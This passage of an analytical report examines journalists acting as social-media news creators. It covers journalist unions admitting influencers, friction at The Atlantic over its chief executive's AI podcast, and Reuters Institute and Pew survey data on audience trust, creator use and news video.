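The Dutch union, the NVJ, lets creators it calls "news-fluencers" join. Thomas Bruning, its general secretary, says the union looks at their independence, income, audience and ethics, and doesn't judge their political positions. It helped Bob Scholte, who founded the left-wing YouTube channel Left Laser, to get a press card and access to the Dutch parliament. The political reporter in the example above could call the tax unfair and still meet the union's standard, as long as nobody was secretly paying her to say it, but the same clip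 would break the BBC's rules.

Denmark's union has gone further by giving influencers and bloggers their own group with a separate board. It has also developed a voluntary ethical code, and an independent council handles complaints about people who sign up to it. The European federation has endorsed both admitting creators and insisting on the difference between creators and journalists, leaving the choice to its members.

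Admitting creators as members could also help unions understand what publishers are asking of their staff. The CMPF post names burnout as one of the biggest problems for individual creators, who have to keep their audience interested and make posts that the platform's software will promote. Journalist-creators still get a salary if they need to stop posting for a month, but they also have their ordinary reporting to do.

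### The chief executive's podcast at The Atlantic

Videos by The Atlantic's chief executive, Nicholas Thompson, have annoyed its newsroom. Thompson, a former technology reporter and editor-in-chief of Wired, began posting a daily video on his personal LinkedIn account. The videos grew into a podcast called *The Most Interesting Thing in AI*, whose guests have included Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI.

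Tani (2026), citing four unnamed people, reported on 4 October in *CEO's podcast sparks tensions atop The Atlantic* that the podcast had caused friction between Thompson and Jeffrey Goldberg, the magazine's editor. Staff complained that Thompson's bookings, intentionally or not, undercut their own efforts to book guests.

The Atlantic's newsroom needs guests for its own shows. Semafor's *The Atlantic beefs up video podcasts* lists several of these shows, including *Galaxy Brain*, presented by the technology writer Charlie Warzel. A well-known technology executive who has just given the chief executive an hour-long interview may see little reason to give Warzel one too, and may expect an easier conversation with someone who runs the business side.

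Owens (2026), in *The Atlantic's CEO enters his influencer era*, defends Thompson. He points out that Thompson tells listeners the podcast is separate from the newsroom, that he has no say over the magazine's journalism, and that he puts the sponsorship money back into the company. Owens considers Thompson's efforts harmless and thinks publishers will have to get used to employees who build their own brands.

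This is a good answer to the charge that Thompson is interfering with the journalism, but the staff's complaint about guests is different. Owens also doesn't discuss a possible conflict of interest. The Atlantic has a deal with OpenAI, which Thompson talked about in Kafka's *The Atlantic's CEO on AI, Billionaire Owners, and Moonlighting as a Creator*, so when he interviews Altman, he is questioning a business partner. A reporter in that position would at least have to tell the audience about the deal, and an editor might give the interview to someone else.

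The Atlantic could give its newsroom the first chance to book any guest both sides want, but someone would have to enforce that rule. Goldberg reports to the board rather than to Thompson, the chief executive, and has no authority over him, so the two would have to agree between themselves or ask the board to decide who gets the next interview.

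## What audiences want from reporters and from creators

People find creators entertaining and easy to understand, and reporters can learn from both qualities. But the people who trust creators most also seem to value their independence, which a newspaper employee can't copy.

Much of the evidence comes from the Digital News Report, an annual audience survey by the Reuters Institute, which also surveyed the executives. *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026) came out in June, five months after the executives announced their plans.

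### How many people get news from creators

The polling company YouGov questioned 97,520 people online in January and February 2026, about 2,000 in each of 48 markets (mostly countries). It set quotas for age, gender and region. Online surveys still miss some older and poorer people, so they tend to overstate internet use, according to the Reuters Institute's *Methodology*. The problem is worst in India and the African countries, where the samples over-represent younger, urban English speakers. In Kenya and Nigeria, nobody over 50 took part.

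The UK figures in this table come from the report's lead author, Jim Egan, in *Are news creators really the new barbarians at the gate?*

| | All 48 markets | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Get news from news creators each week | 27% | 18% |
| Get news from creators of any kind each week | 46% | 25% |
| Say news creators meet most or all of their news needs | 13% | 6% |
| Say news creators meet all of their news needs | 3% | 1% |

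Each market counts equally in the average, so Denmark affects it as much as India does. The unusual samples don't explain the 27%, though. Even if 80% of respondents in India, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa used news creators, the average for the other 44 markets would still be about 22%.

The institute treats the 3% as people who rely only on creators. Some of them probably get news elsewhere too, since people can feel that creators give them everything they need and still watch the evening news.

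In the United States, use of news creators may have stopped growing. The Pew Research Center's *News Influencers Fact Sheet* (2025) reports that 21% of adults regularly got news from "news influencers", its term for people with a large social media following who often post about news or political or social issues, the same share as in 2024. The figure was 38% among adults under 30 and 8% among those aged 65 and over. *1 in 5 Americans Regularly Get News on TikTok* (Matsa, 2026) reports that the overall share getting news on that platform has not changed since 2025, after rising from 3% in 2020. Among under-30s it fell from 43% to 39%, though the drop could be due to chance.

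In December 2025, 36% of American adults told the Pew Research Center that they got local news from influencers. That is higher than the 21% who regularly get any news from influencers, probably because the question about local news also counted occasional use.

### What people like about creators

The Digital News Report asked people to compare news creators with traditional news brands on eight qualities. Respondents as a whole considered creators more entertaining, easier to understand and more relatable, but less trustworthy and less impartial. Nearly three-quarters of these respondents had not used a news creator in the previous week, so many were probably judging them by reputation.

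The 26,780 respondents who had used news creators rated them higher than traditional outlets on all eight qualities, including trust and impartiality. Egan points out that the UK was an exception. British users of news creators thought traditional outlets were more trustworthy and impartial, although they found creators even more entertaining and easier to understand than users elsewhere did.

Users' ratings are bound to favour creators, because people who find a creator unreliable can stop watching, and those who remain are comparing a few people they chose with all traditional media. It would be fairer to ask them to compare their favourite creator with their favourite newspaper.

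Reporters can copy some of what users like about creators. In an interview for a related Reuters Institute project, a 48-year-old American woman said creators were "more relatable than watching someone in a suit behind a desk". A reporter can easily leave the desk and use plainer words.

Nic Newman said in the Reuters Institute's podcast that users trust creators because they see them as personally accountable and free of hidden motives. In the United States and Australia, people think media owners influence the news more than any other group the survey asked about, including politicians and advertisers. A Washington Post reporter who adopts a creator's friendly style still works for a newspaper owned by Jeff Bezos, so the style alone may not make the reporter seem independent.

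Some people who rely heavily on creators for news will be very hard for news organisations to win over. Americans who get all or most of their news from creators are three times as likely as the general population to call creators more trustworthy than mainstream media, according to the Reuters Institute. If they object to the news organisation itself, changing its reporters' style won't help much. News organisations have a better chance with the much larger group who watch creators and also read newspapers.

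Pew asked Americans who regularly get news from influencers why they do so. These are the shares who called each reason a major one:

| Reason | Aged 18–49 | Aged 50 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Help with understanding current events and civic issues | 54% | 54% |
| Speed with breaking news | 52% | 58% |
| Authenticity | 45% | 58% |
| Information that differs from other sources | 44% | 52% |
| Opinions or values that match their own | 35% | 52% |
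| Entertainment | 40% | 30% |
| A feeling of connection with the influencer | 22% | 26% |

Help with understanding events comes well ahead of entertainment and personal connection in both age groups, though people may not like to admit that they watch the news for fun. A reporter who knows a subject well can offer that help without being a natural performer.

Another Pew survey supports the same conclusion. In April 2025, Pew asked 9,397 American adults what they wanted from anyone who gives them news, journalist or not. The largest shares considered honesty (93%), intelligence (89%) and authenticity (82%) important. Only 35% thought humour was important, 33% charisma and 11% popularity, MediaPost reported. Authenticity is a hard goal for a newsroom to set, however, because participants in Pew's focus groups disagreed about what it meant.

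The Pew Research Center's *How Americans View Journalists in the Digital Age* also found that people care more about whether someone knows a subject deeply than whether they work for a news organisation. This supports the plan to make specialist reporters better known, but it also suggests why a publisher might struggle to keep a reporter's audience if the reporter leaves.

### Whether people want reporters' opinions

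In the Digital News Report, 45% of people said they prefer news that doesn't take sides, more than twice as many as prefer news that shares their point of view. And 46% thought news that doesn't take sides was best for other people too. Younger people mostly agreed.

These answers seem to conflict with the popularity of opinionated creators. People may say they want neutral news and then watch something livelier. They may also mean different things by "impartial". Newman called it "slightly odd" that users rate creators as more impartial when so many take sides. He attributed this to creators often being open about their biases, which their audiences appreciate.

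Creators can be popular without being partisan. Hugo Travers, who publishes as HugoDécrypte, explains the news on YouTube and TikTok in a fairly neutral tone. He reaches 28% of French people under 35, twice as many as the broadcaster TF1 or the newspaper Le Figaro. French 18- to 24-year-olds consider news creators more knowledgeable and trustworthy than mainstream media. Travers is unusually successful, so his popularity doesn't show that neutral videos generally do as well as opinionated ones. But a publisher that wants to protect its reputation for fairness can use him as a model.

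In Pew's data on influencers, about half of users aged 50 and over called shared opinions a major reason for getting news from influencers, compared with about a third of younger users. Publishers often want reporters on TikTok in order to reach younger people, so explanation looks like a better choice there than opinion.

Sharing opinions could also damage trust in a reporter's other work. In a Pew survey, more than half of Americans said journalists shouldn't publicly express political or religious views when they report on an issue, and 56% thought journalists were largely unable to keep their own views out of their reporting. A man in one of the focus groups said, "If you're a journalist, let's stick to journalism." The public is more divided about journalists who advocate for the communities they cover, so a local reporter who campaigns for safer roads may have more freedom than one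 who criticises a political party.

### Where people watch news video

Online news video now reaches 77% of people each week. For the first time, a majority watch it in every market in the survey, and in 45 of the 48 markets, it has more viewers than broadcast television news. All of the growth is on third-party platforms. The share who watch on publishers' own sites and apps fell five percentage points in a year to 23%, ten points lower than in 2021.

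People may still be watching as much of what publishers make as before. The survey doesn't measure how many of the videos people saw on YouTube or TikTok came from a newspaper or broadcaster, and it counts viewers rather than minutes watched.

The executives' choice of platforms doesn't closely match where people get news. Facebook is still the most widely used platform for news (43% of people), ahead of YouTube (34%), Instagram (26%) and TikTok (20%). Yet the executives planned to put less effort into Facebook and much more into TikTok. That makes sense if they want to reach young people, since Instagram leads among 18- to 24-year-olds and Facebook's recent growth was strongest among people aged 45 and over. A local newspaper whose subscribers are mostly over 45 might do better to put its reporters' videos on Facebook.

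Most people on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok see news only while they are there for something else. Among Americans who regularly get news from influencers, 69% told the Pew Research Center that they mostly just come across it. They may pay little attention to who employs the person talking, and so may not learn which newspaper a reporter works for. In the Pew survey, 21% weren't sure whether most of the influencers they get news from are independent or work with a news organisation.

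Among people who get news on social media, 36% say they always or often click through to the original source. The real figure is probably lower, because people tend to overestimate how often they do such things, and many videos have no link to click.

### Whether creators replace traditional news

People who use news creators are more likely than other people to get online news from traditional sources. Among them, 60% get online news from sources outside social media and video networks, mainly publishers' sites and apps, compared with 51% of all respondents. Users of news creators make up 27% of respondents, which implies that the share among non-users is about 48%, a gap of about 12 points.

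Egan finds the same pattern for individual British publishers. The Guardian reaches 15% of UK respondents online each week but 25% of those who use news creators, while Sky News reaches 13% and 19%. In the United States, research described by the Benton Institute also found that people who get news from creators are highly engaged, use a wide range of sources, and turn to organisations more than to individuals.

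None of this shows that creators send people to newspapers. Someone very interested in politics is likely to both watch creators and read The Guardian, and would probably still read it if the creators disappeared.

Most of the executives feared that creators would take time away from publishers, and the figures can't rule that out either. Suppose someone used to read The Guardian every day, but now reads it only on Saturdays and watches creators during the week. The survey would count that person as a Guardian reader in both years. To find out, researchers would need to follow the same people over time and measure how long they spend with each source.

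### Whether trust is moving to individuals

Many executives believed that trust was moving from institutions to personalities, but audience research only partly supports this. In the Digital News Report, trust in news overall fell to 37%, the lowest since measurements began in 2015, and to 25% in the United States, but trust in the most widely used news brands held up better. Just 22% of people trusted news on social media. People seem to use it mainly because it is convenient, so paying more attention to it doesn't necessarily mean they trust it more.

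Eddy (2026) reports in *Americans’ Trust in Information From News Organizations Has Risen* that 62% of American adults had a lot of or some trust in information from national news organisations in September 2026, up from 56% a year earlier. The increase reversed just over half of the earlier fall from 67% in March 2025 to 56%. Trust rose among supporters of both parties, while trust in information from social media barely changed.

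Pew's 62% and the Digital News Report's 25% are compatible because the surveys asked different questions. Someone can have some trust in national news organisations without trusting most news most of the time. The executives' belief is about trust in individual creators, which neither question covers.

Trusting creators may not mean trusting news organisations less. *Influencing the news* (2025), a journal article on followers and non-followers of social media influencers, found that people who trusted influencers' news tended to trust the news media more. Interacting with that content did not reduce their trust in news media. The two kinds of trust may go together because some people are more trusting than others.

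### Journalists whom audiences already count as creators

The Digital News Report compares independent creators with news outlets, so its comparisons don't show what people think of a newspaper reporter who makes creator-style videos. The closest evidence in the survey is whom people named when asked about creators. In Denmark, Norway, Germany and Sweden, many of those named were journalists or presenters from traditional media who had expanded onto social platforms while staying with their employers.

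This is encouraging for publishers because it shows that some people will accept an employee of a news organisation as a creator. But these countries have relatively strong established news brands and few independent news creators for such journalists to compete with. In Denmark, only about 10% of people use news creators each week, which corresponds to about 200 of the survey's respondents there.

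Many of the people named were also well known from television or radio before they went on social media. Jan Böhmermann had a weekly television show to build on, while a court reporter at a regional newspaper usually starts with no audience. The survey also leaves out journalists who tried to build a following on social media and remained unknown.

Journalist-creators seem to be less prominent in the United States. Only 10% of Americans who get news from influencers say most of those influencers are connected to a news organisation, and another 17% say they follow an even mix of connected and independent ones. Reporters there have to compete with many more independent creators.

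### What experiments have found

In *Look me in the eyes*, Atad and Cohen (2024) tested whether a more personal style makes people trust a journalist. They showed 255 people a journalist who addressed viewers either directly or indirectly. Direct address gave viewers a stronger sense of parasocial interaction, the feeling of being in an exchange with someone on screen who can't see or hear them. Viewers who felt this more strongly also found the journalist and the news more credible, and enjoyed the news more.

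The experiment gives good evidence that viewers feel a sense of contact with a journalist who addresses them directly. The evidence that this feeling creates trust is weaker, because the researchers could control how the journalist spoke but not how strongly each viewer responded. Viewers who already found the journalist credible may have felt more contact for that reason.

In an earlier experiment, Rosaen, Dibble and Hartmann (2019, *Does the experience of parasocial interaction enhance persuasiveness*) varied how the presenter of short health videos addressed 465 viewers. Direct address again increased viewers' sense of contact, but it had no significant effect on how persuasive they found the message or on their attitude to the recommended behaviour. Health advice isn't news, and a viewer can believe a reporter without being persuaded to do anything. Still, the result gives publishers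 reason not to assume that viewers who feel closer to a reporter will also trust the reporter more.

Both experiments tested only a small part of what creators do. Television newsreaders have looked into the camera for decades, but viewers don't usually think of them as creators. Jokes, fast cuts and stories about the reporter's own life could have different effects, and some might reduce trust among older subscribers while increasing it among younger viewers.

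Atad and Cohen also measured trust in the journalist and the news item, but a newspaper needs some of that trust to extend to the newspaper itself. To test whether it does, a newspaper could film one reporter presenting the same facts in a traditional style and in a creator's style, and show each version to a random half of a group of non-subscribers. A few weeks later, it could ask them whether they trust the reporter and the newspaper, and whether they remember that the reporter works there.
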